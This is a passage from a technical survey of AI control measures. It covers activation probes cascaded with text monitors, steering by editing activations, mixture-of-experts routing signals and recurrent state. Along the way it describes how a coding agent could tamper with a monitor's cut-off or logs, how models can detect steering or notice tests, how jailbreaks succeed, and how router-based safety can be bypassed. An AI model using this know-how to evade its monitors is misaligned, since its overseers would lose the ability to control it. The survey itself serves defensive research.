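| Probe, then text monitor | 85.5 | 200 | 90 | 9,999 |
| Alarm if either one flags | 99.5 | 29,797 | 95 | 19,998 |

The cascade performs worse when both monitors raise false alarms on the same exchanges. If the text monitor also flags every harmless exchange that the probe flags, the second stage removes none of these false alarms, and the cascade performs no better than the probe alone. Shared misses don't reduce the number of attacks the cascade catches, because an attack escapes if even one monitor misses it.

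Shared misses hurt the other design, where each monitor is supposed to catch what the other overlooks. It misses one attack in 200 if the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, but one in 20 if they are shared. Designers should therefore run both monitors on the same labelled exchanges and count the mistakes they share, since multiplying their separate error rates can give a badly wrong estimate of the combined miss rate.

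A cascade can't catch an attack that the probe misses, so the probe's cut-off should be lower than if the probe worked alone. If a lower cut-off raised the probe's recall to 98% and its false positive rate to 5%, the cascade would catch about 93 attacks with 1,000 false alarms, again assuming that the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the text monitor's. The text monitor would have to read about 50,000 exchanges, five times as many as before.

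The response to a high probe score depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A company might let the probe alone hold a command for a few seconds while the text monitor checks it, but require both to flag the command before ending the session or calling a reviewer. The company could also steer the model towards a safe reply by editing its activations.

### Costs in deployed systems

Anthropic uses this kind of cascade to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to avoid running a separate classifier. Linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra compute. Fine-tuning only the model's final layer as a detector worked better, outperforming separate classifiers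 a quarter of the model's size.

The later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) runs a probe on all traffic and a more powerful classifier on suspicious exchanges. The second classifier judges a reply together with the conversation before it, because an attacker can disguise harmful content so that the reply looks harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this is a fortieth of the compute used by the team's baseline classifier. It also reports that the system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 refusals per million exchanges, which is not far from the 286 alarms in the worked example.

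In October 2026, Goodfire published its own cyber monitors for Kimi K3 in *Training and deploying production cyber monitors on Kimi K3*. These monitors also run inside an inference engine, but Alfano and colleagues point out that Goodfire didn't openly release the code that connects the monitors to the engine. Reflection AI explains how to use its probe with two common engines, vLLM and SGLang.

| System | Reported cost | Conditions |
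|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | about 1% more compute | probe on all traffic, larger classifier on suspicious exchanges |
| Alfano and colleagues, shared GPU | 4.8% less output | 64 users, each token held until scored |
| Alfano and colleagues, extra GPU | 0.6% less output and 25% more GPUs | 64 users, each token held until scored |
| Khatri | about 2.7% more time per token | eight inline probes, GPT-2 on a laptop |

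These percentages measure different things, so they don't show which system has the lowest overhead. Anthropic's figure also depends on how much traffic the probe escalates, so a burst of attacks would raise it. Still, all the figures are small compared with the overhead of having a second large model read every exchange.

### Who can run these monitors

An activation monitor has to run where the model runs. The developer of a closed model can build one, and so can anyone who hosts an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. A customer of a closed model needs the provider's cooperation to use one. The provider could send a probe's output with each response without revealing the weights or activations. Khatri's library includes a sample server that does this.

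The largest systems run across many GPUs, so using probes on them takes more than hosting the model. Khatri has tested the vLLM version of Undercurrent with only one worker process, and that version doesn't support some of the optimisations that make vLLM fast. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, whose size and mixture-of-experts layers make the work harder.

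Whoever runs the monitor also has to protect it from the model. A coding agent with access to its company's servers might be able to raise a probe's cut-off, delete the monitor's logs or change a check from failing closed to failing open. The monitor's settings and logs should be on machines the agent can't access, and a command should run only after the monitor approves it.

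## Changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations

When a monitor flags a coding agent's command, the mildest response is to hold the command until someone has checked it. A control design can also intervene more deeply:

- Hold an action for review. Nothing inside the model changes, and a false alarm only causes a delay.
- Stop generation. The user loses the rest of the reply.
- Sample again. The software discards the reply and draws another from the same model. If one reply in ten is harmful, the next is probably harmless, but a model that reliably chooses the harmful action will choose it again.
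- Edit activations. Software changes the vectors inside the model during one request, and the model carries on from the edited state.
- Change weights. The developer retrains the model, which affects all later requests.

If the harm comes from a single action, such as deleting a database, holding the action is usually best, because it works whether or not anyone understands the model. Editing activations is more useful when there is no single action to hold, such as when a chatbot gradually starts encouraging a user's delusions over many turns. An edit can redirect the chatbot without ending the conversation. Edits can also affect reasoning that the model never writes down. During evaluations, they can reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which holding or blocking its output can't do.

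### Adding and removing a direction

Most edits use a vector *v* that represents some property, scaled to length 1. Software can add a multiple of *v* to the residual stream or remove the part of the stream that lies along it:

- adding: *h*′ = *h* + *αv*
- removing: *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Suppose the stream had only two entries, with *h* = (2, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The component of *h* along *v* is *h* · *v* = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Adding *αv* with *α* = 3 gives (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4), which raises the component to 5. Removing the component from the original *h* gives (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a component of 0. Neither edit changes the part of *h* at right angles to *v*.

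Adding *v* to the activations shifts every token's activation by the same amount, including those that already have a large component along *v*. Removing *v* sets that component to zero, which can be abnormal if the component is 2 on ordinary text.

Researchers usually find *v* by running the model on pairs of contrasting prompts. For test awareness, one prompt in each pair could state that the model is in a test and the other that it is in real use. Researchers then take the difference between the two groups' mean activations, as for a simple probe, and scale it to length 1. With many varied pairs, accidental differences in wording tend to cancel out.

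Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering in 2023. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes it as finding directions in a model's activations for concepts such as honesty, then adding or subtracting them. Circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, instead change the model's weights, training it to disrupt its own internal representations in harmful situations, so no separate software has to make the edit. Dung and Mai warn that such techniques might fail if the relevant behaviour has no stable internal representation.

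### How strong an edit can be

A small steering strength *α* may have no effect, while a large one damages the model's other abilities. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) steered four open-weight models towards 50 concepts at increasing strengths. While the text stayed mostly fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the model's most likely 2.5%. In Llama and Mistral, substantial probability moved to other tokens only at strengths that made the text much less fluent. An edit can therefore make a refusal more likely when it was already plausible, but forcing an implausible one is likely to garble the reply.

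A designer can measure the damage by comparing the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text with and without the edit. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities don't change and grows as they differ more. A designer can compare steering vectors fairly by choosing a divergence in advance and setting each vector's *α* to produce it, since any vector looks powerful if *α* is large enough. But an edit that barely affects predictions on encyclopaedia sentences could still make a coding agent fail, so the designer should also test the model on its actual work.

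### Properties that a probe can read but steering can't change

A designer who has already trained a probe might hope to reuse its weights as *v*. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this on Pythia, a family of open-weight models with published copies from many points in training. The study covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. Its four groups of tasks required short answers. Some tasks included distracting cues or required answers that went against the model's learned expectations.

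Xun trained a linear probe to read the target property from the residual stream for each combination of model size, training step and task group. From step 1,000 onwards, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size. The models' own outputs predicted the correct label much less accurately. The largest model's output scores had an AUROC of only 0.524 at step 1,000 and did not reach 0.909 until the end of training.

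Xun then added the probe's direction, with length 1, at the place where the probe read it. The outcome was the change in the answer margin, which is the correct token's score minus the highest score of any other token. Random directions of the same length provided a baseline:

- *z* = (average effect of the probe's direction − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of the random directions' effects

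Values of *z* between −2 and 2 counted as no effect, and 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step were in this range. In four others, all at step 1,000 or 2,000, steering towards the correct answer lowered its margin. Steering helped significantly only in the largest model at step 8,000 (*z* = 2.49), and that effect was gone by step 16,000.

If the edits had no real effect and the noise followed a normal distribution, about two of the 48 values would fall outside the range by chance, so the single positive result is weak evidence. The harmful results are somewhat more convincing because they all came early in training.

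During training, the typical size of the stream's component along the probe's direction doubled in the smallest model and grew 57-fold in the largest, from 0.038 to 2.16. Yet an edit of length 1 never changed the answer margin by more than 0.016. Xun concludes that the models represented the property more and more strongly along this direction but made relatively less use of it in producing their output.

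Edit size may explain some of the results. In the largest model, an edit of length 1 was about 26 times the size of the typical component at step 1,000 but less than half its size at the end. Oversized edits could therefore explain the early harm. Weak edits probably don't explain the later results, because Xun found no effect at any tested strength in the inert cases.

Xun infers that probes can detect information in a model's activations long before edits along the probes' directions can control its behaviour, and that a safety case based on probe accuracy alone doesn't show that anyone can control the model. This is a sound warning about reusing probe directions. The study is weaker evidence about steering in general, because it made edits at a single site, measured short answers and used models without chat training. A replication with two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, found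 a weaker version of the same pattern.

The case for sensors should also be treated with some caution, because the largest model could barely do the tasks at step 1,000, so a near-perfect probe may have been detecting a feature of the prompt rather than the model's own judgement.

### Why a good probe can be a poor lever

A model may not use the property that a probe detects. Even if it does, the direction that best detects the property may not be the best one for changing it.

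Suppose again that the stream has two entries, which vary independently. Between texts with and without the property, the first entry differs by 2 on average and the second by 0.5. Within each group, the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. The best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance:

- mean difference: (2, 0.5)
- best probe: (2/4, 0.5/0.25) = (0.5, 2)

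The property shows up mainly in the first entry, but the probe relies mostly on the second because that entry is less noisy. The probe's direction is 62° away from the mean difference, so a push along the probe's direction moves the stream only 47% as far along the mean difference as an equal push along the mean difference itself.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested a range of directions, including the mean difference, in three finished chat models, and compared their steering at equal side effects. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, however, steering with the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference.

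The effect of an edit also depends on the context. Shafran and Geva approximate it as a product:

- effect ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how sensitive the model's output is to any movement along *v*. Responsiveness is high when the concept is already a realistic option in the context, but not yet certain. Alignment measures whether the resulting change favours the concept over other tokens. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that an edit meant to promote a concept suppressed it. Such reversals may explain the harmful cases in Xun's study.

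The models' output was sensitive to only about 1% of the available dimensions. When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to the most influential directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, but median classification accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. A designer could accept that loss to use one direction for both detection and steering, but using separate directions is simpler.

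Some directions are risky to edit because the model also uses them for ordinary tasks. In a study of errors on medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that 88% of the signal its probe used to identify one kind of error was shared with computation relevant to the task. Erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The probe's confidence in a given case also didn't predict whether steering would help.

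### Cases where steering changed behaviour

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) had more success with a different kind of direction, which contrasts chat models' ordinary state as a helpful assistant with their state while playing other characters, using 275 roles. The goal was to resist jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without an edit, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

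Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful replies, often by redirecting the answer and not by refusing. Steering far in the opposite direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. The researchers then developed activation capping, which changes the stream only when its component along *v* falls below a threshold *τ*:

- *h*′ = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

With *h* · *v* = 2 and *τ* = 3, the minimum is −1, so the edit adds *v* and raises the component to 3. If the component is 5, the minimum is 0 and *h* doesn't change.

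Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same kinds of tests, so the reduction could be smaller on new attacks. Without capping, 65% to 89% of attacks succeeded. Even a 60% reduction would leave 26% to 36% succeeding, so capping can't be a design's only safeguard.

| | Xun | *The Assistant Axis*, capping |
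|---|---|---|
| Direction | probe weights | difference between average states |
| Place | one site | 8 of 64 layers in Qwen, 16 of 80 in Llama |
| Strength | fixed amounts, mainly length 1 | just enough to reach a typical value |
| Models | training checkpoints up to 12 billion parameters | finished chat models with 32 and 70 billion |
| Outcome | margin between answer tokens | harmful replies, as graded by a language model |

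These studies differ in too many ways to identify a single cause, but other results help. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* shows that the choice of direction matters even in finished models. The number of layers probably matters too, since *Assistant Axis* got useful effects only by capping activations at several layers at once. Finishing pre-training isn't enough to make steering work, because steering had no effect in any of the six Pythia models at the last checkpoint, but chat training could still make a difference.

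Steering can also make tests more realistic. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints, a kind of optional code annotation, mainly when it recognised a test. They then made it behave in tests as it would in use by steering it with a vector built from the original model, before this training. This is encouraging for control because a developer could build a vector from an earlier version of a model that hasn't learned the unwanted behaviour.

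Anthropic used a similar method on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. This may mean ordinary tests underestimate such behaviour. It may also mean suspecting a test helps the model recognise misuse, in which case the edit removed a useful safeguard.

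A change in behaviour doesn't prove that an edit worked through the intended concept. AISI researchers repeated Anthropic's approach on the open-weight model GLM-5, using a blackmail test. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that a vector built from sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as one aimed at test awareness. Designers should therefore compare a steering vector with many unrelated ones of the same strength.

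Building a new steering vector for each model is safer than transferring one from another model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used a linear map to carry directions between three model families. Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while steering vectors kept anywhere from 44% to 93% of their effect. Where to edit also depends on the architecture. In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers can edit individual experts, and in a looped transformer, an edit can take effect on each pass.

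An uncooperative model might notice the edit. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models can learn to detect steering and gives a formula for how detectable it should be:

- detectability = *α* × √(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*), where Σ describes how activations normally vary

Steering is easier to detect when *α* is larger and when the direction is one along which activations normally vary little. In the two-entry example, steering along the probe's direction is about 2.8 times as detectable as steering along the mean difference at the same *α*, which is another reason not to steer along a probe's weights.

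### Letting a probe switch the edit on

An edit that runs on every token affects harmless requests too. In triggered steering, a probe first decides whether the edit is needed:

- if *p* > cut-off, *h*′ = *h* + *αv*; otherwise, *h*′ = *h*

Suppose a probe flags 90 of 100 harmful exchanges and 9,999 of 999,900 harmless ones, as in the earlier cascade. Suppose also that the edit prevents harm in 60% of the harmful exchanges it is applied to and spoils 2% of the harmless ones. Steering only the flagged exchanges would then prevent 54 harmful replies and spoil about 200 harmless ones. Steering every exchange would prevent 60 but spoil about 20,000. Blocking every flagged exchange would stop all 90 but refuse 9,999 harmless requests.

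*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested triggered steering on factual questions. A probe flagged questions that the model probably couldn't answer, and the edit then pushed the model towards answering "I don't know". The table shows the percentage-point rise in abstentions on questions where the model had originally given inconsistent wrong answers and on questions it had originally answered correctly.

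| Model | Uncertain errors, always steered | Uncertain errors, triggered | Correct answers, always steered | Correct answers, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 29 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen | 30 | 25 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma | 18 | 17 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The trigger protected correct answers in Llama and Qwen, but Llama lost a third of the benefit because the probe missed many errors. Weaker steering on every question could also protect correct answers, but it produced fewer useful abstentions than the trigger in all three models when both methods lost the same number of correct answers. For Llama, a trigger based on the uncertainty of the model's first output token worked better than the probe, so an output-based trigger that takes little compute is also worth testing.

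When a probe is wrong, steering can also turn a model's correct answer into an incorrect one. *Say What You Know* (2026), which studies probe-gated steering in models that process images and text, counts these cases separately from the errors that steering corrects. Overall accuracy can hide them, because it still rises when steering corrects ten answers and makes eight correct ones wrong.

Several methods try to limit the damage from false alarms:

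- *REACT* (2026) sets the cut-off to catch as many harmful cases as possible while flagging at most 5% of harmless ones. It rejects any trigger that catches fewer than 60% of harmful cases.
- *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tries up to five strengths after the trigger and uses the smallest one that changes the response enough.
- *GAPS* (2026) chooses which entries of the vector to edit at each step. It reduced toxic output from Gemma 3 from 6.52% to 0.48% at the same cost to the model's abilities as the methods it was compared with.

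Activation capping has a built-in trigger, but its threshold can fail outside the data that researchers used to set it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the ordinary assistant state of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Only English was above the English threshold. In the other 30 languages, the cap would edit the model's average ordinary state, most heavily in languages with little training text. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure how much this would harm replies.

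The steering direction transferred between languages better than the threshold did. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant, using each language's own direction raised the rate of harmful replies by only 2.1 percentage points more than using the English one. A designer might therefore use one direction for all languages but set a separate threshold for each, after checking both on ordinary conversations.

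Triggered edits also raise the question of whether to tell users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to make the model less effective on some requests about developing advanced AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, its methods included steering vectors and prompt changes, and users would not be notified. The original *System Card* estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism, Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Flagged requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users can see the switch.

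Steering a model without telling users makes it harder for an attacker to learn what triggers the safeguard, but it also hides false alarms from the people best placed to report them. A researcher who receives a subtly worse answer may blame the experiment or the model. If an operator uses hidden steering, reviewers should at least compare a sample of steered replies with the model's unsteered replies to the same prompts.

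## Mixture-of-experts models: reading and changing the routing

Probes and steering vectors work on the residual stream of any transformer. In a mixture-of-experts model, a control design can also read and edit the routing, which is the model's selection, at each layer, of the experts that will process a token.

### How the router selects experts

In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks the few experts (separate blocks of neurons) that will process a token. The router is a learned matrix *R* with one row per expert. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, describe the usual steps, where *h* is the token's vector and *k* is the number of experts that run:

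- scores: *z* = *Rh*
- probabilities: *pₑ* = exp(*zₑ*) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …)
- selection: keep the *k* experts with the highest probabilities
- weights: *gₑ* = *pₑ* divided by the sum of the selected experts' probabilities
- output: the sum of *gₑ* × expert*ₑ*(*h*) over the selected experts

Suppose a layer runs two of its four experts on each token, and for one token the experts' scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so only experts 1 and 2 run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 returns (1, 0) and expert 2 returns (0, 2), the layer adds (0.73, 0.54) to the residual stream.

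Subtracting 1.5 from expert 1's score changes only the two selected experts' weights, to 0.38 and 0.62. Subtracting 3 removes expert 1 from the selection, and expert 3 runs in its place. The effect of an edit to the router can therefore be small up to some strength and then increase suddenly.

Real models have many more experts, which add parameters without adding opaque serial depth. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs eight of them per token. Some models also have shared experts that run for every token. The router doesn't select these, so routing logs don't record them and editing the routing doesn't switch them off.

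### What a routing log records

A log of the selected experts takes up much less space than a log of the residual stream. For one token in Qwen3-30B-A3B, it contains 48 × 8 = 384 expert numbers, which fit in one byte each. The residual stream at the same 48 layers has 2,048 numbers per layer and takes up 196,608 bytes at two bytes each, or 512 times as much. For a run of 100,000 tokens, the expert log takes up 38 megabytes and the residual stream 20 gigabytes. A company could therefore log the expert choices of every run in case investigators need to replay it. Storing all 128 router scores per layer would take a sixteenth of the space of the residual stream.

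The routing log leaves out much of the information in the model's activations. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) found that similar activations lead to similar router scores, but that different activations can also produce similar scores. A layer's scores are *z* = *Rh*, where *h* is the router's input and *R* is its weight matrix, so a linear probe on the scores, *u* · *z*, is also a linear probe on the input, (*Rᵀu*) · *h*. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, such a probe can use only a 128-dimensional subspace of the 2,048-dimensional input.

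Routing logs may also be sensitive. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) studies whether they reveal which private examples a developer used to fine-tune a model. A company should protect these logs like other records of user data.

### Routing signals compared with residual-stream probes

Three studies each trained probes on a model's routing and on its residual stream. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) tried to detect whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct. Wang and colleagues sorted a model's written reasoning into six types, such as planning, deriving and checking. They scored their probes by macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the types and reaches 1 for a perfect probe. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (Guo, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) asked models that process images about objects missing from the picture.

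| Property | Measure | Routing, one layer | Routing, several layers | Residual stream, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step, eight models | AUROC | 0.80–0.88 | not tested | 0.83–0.91 |
| Type of reasoning, Qwen3-30B-A3B | macro-F1 | 0.608 | 0.659 (nine layers) | 0.658 |
| Missing object, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | AUROC | 0.984 | 0.999 (48 layers) | 0.998 |

When each probe used a single layer, the residual stream did better than the routing in every model. Combining the routing from nine layers closed the gap, but a residual-stream probe can combine layers too. When Wang and colleagues compressed the residual stream from the same nine layers to the same number of features, it scored 0.657, equal to the combined routing.

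These results used the scores or probabilities of all the experts. Logs of only the selected experts are much smaller but gave worse results. In Du and colleagues' study, the selected experts and their weights gave an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79. The selected experts without their weights gave 0.70 in one model and 0.67 in another, while a classifier that counted words in the solution step reached 0.74. A company that logs only which experts ran, to save space, may get a weaker signal than the text provides.

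None of the three comparisons tested deception or harmful requests, which matter most for control. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did detect harmful requests from routing. It trained a linear detector on the number of processor threads working for each expert while a model read a prompt. The detector's AUROC was above 0.91 for kinds of harm missing from its training data. An outside auditor could use this method without seeing users' prompts or the model's activations. That AUROC doesn't show whether a residual-stream probe on the same models would catch more.

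A designer who adds routing data to an existing monitor also needs a control for false gains. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) built a test in which routing held no information about errors beyond what the model's outputs already showed. A small neural-network probe still appeared to gain from routing in 308 of 600 evaluations, while a linear probe never did. Replacing the routing data with random numbers produced the same false gain in 80 of 120 evaluations, so random features make a good baseline.

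Guo and colleagues also had software ask the model to check the picture and answer again whenever their probe predicted that an object was missing. This raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 67% to 89%, compared with 86% when the model rechecked every picture. On a second set of pictures, the probe, with its cut-off unchanged, wrongly flagged 79 of the 115 that contained the object. Accuracy still rose from 83% to 96%, because needless rechecks made only about 8% of correct answers wrong. The same false alarm rate would make the probe useless for blocking an agent's commands.

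### Mixtral on benign and harmful prompts

Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, looked for individual experts that respond specifically to harmful prompts. Mixtral 8x7B has 256 experts, eight in each of 32 layers, and runs two per layer. Siddiky recorded which experts the model selected on ten benign and ten harmful prompts. By the study's cut-off, 216 experts were about equally active on both groups, 22 were more active on benign prompts, and 18 were more active on harmful ones. Under a second measure, based on how strongly each expert's routing affected the model's predictions, 245 were classed as shared between the two groups.

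With only ten prompts in each group, some of the differences probably come from the prompts' topics or from chance. Single experts separate the groups only weakly, but this is compatible with Lv and colleagues' result because a linear detector can add up many small differences. In Guo and colleagues' probe, for example, the largest of 6,144 weights was only 0.16% of the total.

Siddiky then switched off two different sets of five experts and compared Mixtral's answers to 100 harmful prompts with and without each edit:

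| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals without the edit | 24 | 34 |
| Refusals with the edit | 14 | 22 |
| Changed from refusing to complying | 18 | 15 |
| Changed from complying to refusing | 8 | 3 |

The two unedited runs differed by ten refusals, about as much as the net change from either edit. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 3 less than 1% of the time. The evidence of a real effect is therefore stronger for the second set. Siddiky didn't test whether damaging five random experts would also weaken refusals.

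Some refusals survived both edits and new ones appeared, so refusal in Mixtral doesn't seem to depend on one small set of experts. A monitor that watched only a few supposed safety experts would be easy to evade.

### Steering through the router

Editing many experts at once has had larger effects. *MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu et al., 2026) adds fixed amounts to selected router scores while the model reads a prompt. Across seven models, this raised the average share of multi-turn jailbreaks that failed from 52.5% to 83.9%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 4.3%. Against attackers who knew about the defence and adapted to it, the share rose from 30.7% to 74.3%. The same technique can also make models refuse less, as the team showed with adult content, so its settings need as much protection from the model as a monitor's settings do.

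An expert's association with a behaviour poorly predicts the effect of switching that expert off. Wang and colleagues wanted to stop models from rechecking answers they had already found. Suppressing experts associated with checking made Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning 5% longer. Suppressing experts associated with planning worked better, because each new round of checking began with a plan. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, suppressing the planning experts shortened the output by a median of 30.4% and never lowered accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen experts made the output longer in 14 of the 16 combinations. A company that uses this method to save computing power should check that its text monitor still works on the shorter reasoning.

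Du and colleagues tested whether editing the routing transfers the information that a probe reads from it. While a model judged one solution step, they replaced its router scores with scores recorded on another step. Doing this at every layer shifted the judgement in all nine models. But only one model moved further towards "incorrect" with scores from a wrong step than with scores from a correct one. When they instead replaced the residual stream at a single layer, eight models showed this difference. As with Xun's probe directions, a signal that is easy to read can be a poor means of changing the model's behaviour. For this property, a designer could monitor the router but should edit the residual stream.

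### Retraining the experts that jailbreaks reach

Because experts are separate parts, a developer can also retrain some and leave the rest alone. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this avoids a flaw in ordinary safety training, which updates all of a model's weights. Such training can teach the router to send attacks to experts that already refuse, while leaving the experts that comply largely unchanged.

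The test used OLMoE, a small open model. Before safety training, it gave harmless responses to 10% to 47% of jailbreak prompts, and ordinary safety training raised this to between 99% and 100%. Forcing the trained model to use the expert choices it had made before the training lowered the rate to between 54% and 61%. The training had therefore repaired some experts, but much of the improvement depended on the new routing.

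Their method, RASA, starts with pairs of prompts: a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. Training then alternates between two steps:

- Freeze the router and train only the experts that are more active on the jailbroken versions, about 10% to 15% of the total, to refuse.
- Freeze the experts and train the router to send the jailbroken version along much the same route as the plain request.

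The table shows results after training on three kinds of jailbreak together, as judged by a language model.

| | OLMoE before | OLMoE after | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses, FlipAttack | 47% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Harmless responses, DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Harmless responses, Persuasion | 24% | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Refusals of safe but sensitive questions | 17% | 24% | 5% | 24% |

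OLMoE still gave harmless responses 94% to 96% of the time when forced to use its original routing. Restoring the retrained experts' original weights reduced the rate from 100% to 31%, while restoring those of the same number of random experts left it at 92%. This is much stronger evidence that particular experts matter than the Mixtral study offers, although in this case the training had concentrated the refusals in those experts.

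RASA protects against a narrower range of attacks than the table suggests. Qwen3 trained only on Persuasion attacks gave no harmless responses to FlipAttack. An automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded in about half of its attempts, even against an extended version of RASA. An attack designed to steer around the retrained experts succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 60% after ordinary safety training. RASA made Qwen3 refuse safe questions nearly five times as often, though ordinary safety training raised the refusal rate on such questions to at least 50%.

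### SafeMoE: a safe router over unsafe experts

*Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang et al., 2026) takes the opposite approach and relies on the router for safety. Its system, SafeMoE, adds 18 adapters (small sets of extra weights) to Mistral-7B, a dense model, to serve as experts. The team trained each adapter only on harmful answers from a different category, such as cybercrime. They then froze the adapters and trained a router on 800 safe and informative answers written by GPT-4. For each token, the router picks two adapters at every layer and weights their outputs.

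On harmful questions from all the categories, the share of safe answers rose from 17.4% for Mistral-7B to 90.8%. The average informativeness of the safe answers, as graded by a language model, rose from 5.6 to 8.1 out of 10. The safe examples had trained only the router, so the improvement must have come from its choices and weights. Ordinary adapters trained on the harmful and safe answers together, without a router, gave safe answers at most 9.5% of the time.

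The router still needed suitable experts. When the adapters were trained on general material about medicine, finance and similar fields, only 9% to 24% of answers were safe after the same router training. SafeMoE also scored somewhat lower on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. An automated jailbreaking method succeeded on 1% of requests from one benchmark but 25% of those from another.

SafeMoE's main weakness for a control design is that the harmful knowledge stays in the experts. Hashemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the weights could bypass the router or merge the unsafe adapters into the base model. SafeMoE therefore suits a hosted model better than one whose weights are public. RASA's safeguard is harder to remove because it changes the experts. Developers who have kept a copy of their model from before safety training can run Liang and colleagues'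 forced-routing test on it. A large drop in harmless responses would mean that an attacker could undo much of the safety training by changing the routing alone.

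## Recurrent layers, stored memory and shared internal state

Unlike a mixture-of-experts router, which chooses experts afresh for every token, a recurrent layer carries a block of numbers from one token to the next and updates it at each token. Information can build up in these numbers over thousands of tokens without appearing in the text, and people can't read the numbers themselves. This problem is worse when a model saves vectors for later sessions or passes them to other models.

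### How a recurrent layer updates its state

While an attention layer's cache grows with every token, a recurrent layer compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state, which saves memory but makes exact recall harder. Many current models therefore combine both kinds of layer. Of Kimi K3's 93 layers, 69 are recurrent and 24 use attention, according to Moonshot AI's model card.

The main kinds of recurrent layer are state-space layers, such as Mamba, and gated delta networks. In a gated delta network, the state *S* is a matrix that works like a lookup table: multiplying it by a key returns a value. For each token, the layer computes a key *k*, a value *v* and two gates, *α* and *β*. It then updates the state in two steps, which *SWGDN* (2026) writes as:

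- decay: *S̄ₜ* = *αₜSₜ*₋₁
- correction: *Sₜ* = *S̄ₜ* + *βₜ*(*vₜ* − *S̄ₜkₜ*)*kₜ*ᵀ

Suppose the state returns (4, 0) for the key (1, 0) and (0, 2) for the key (0, 1). A new token has the key (1, 0), the value (1, 3), *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 1. The decay halves both stored values, to (2, 0) and (0, 1). The correction then replaces the first value with (1, 3) and leaves the second unchanged. With *β* = 0.5, the correction would move the first value only halfway to (1, 3), giving (1.5, 1.5).

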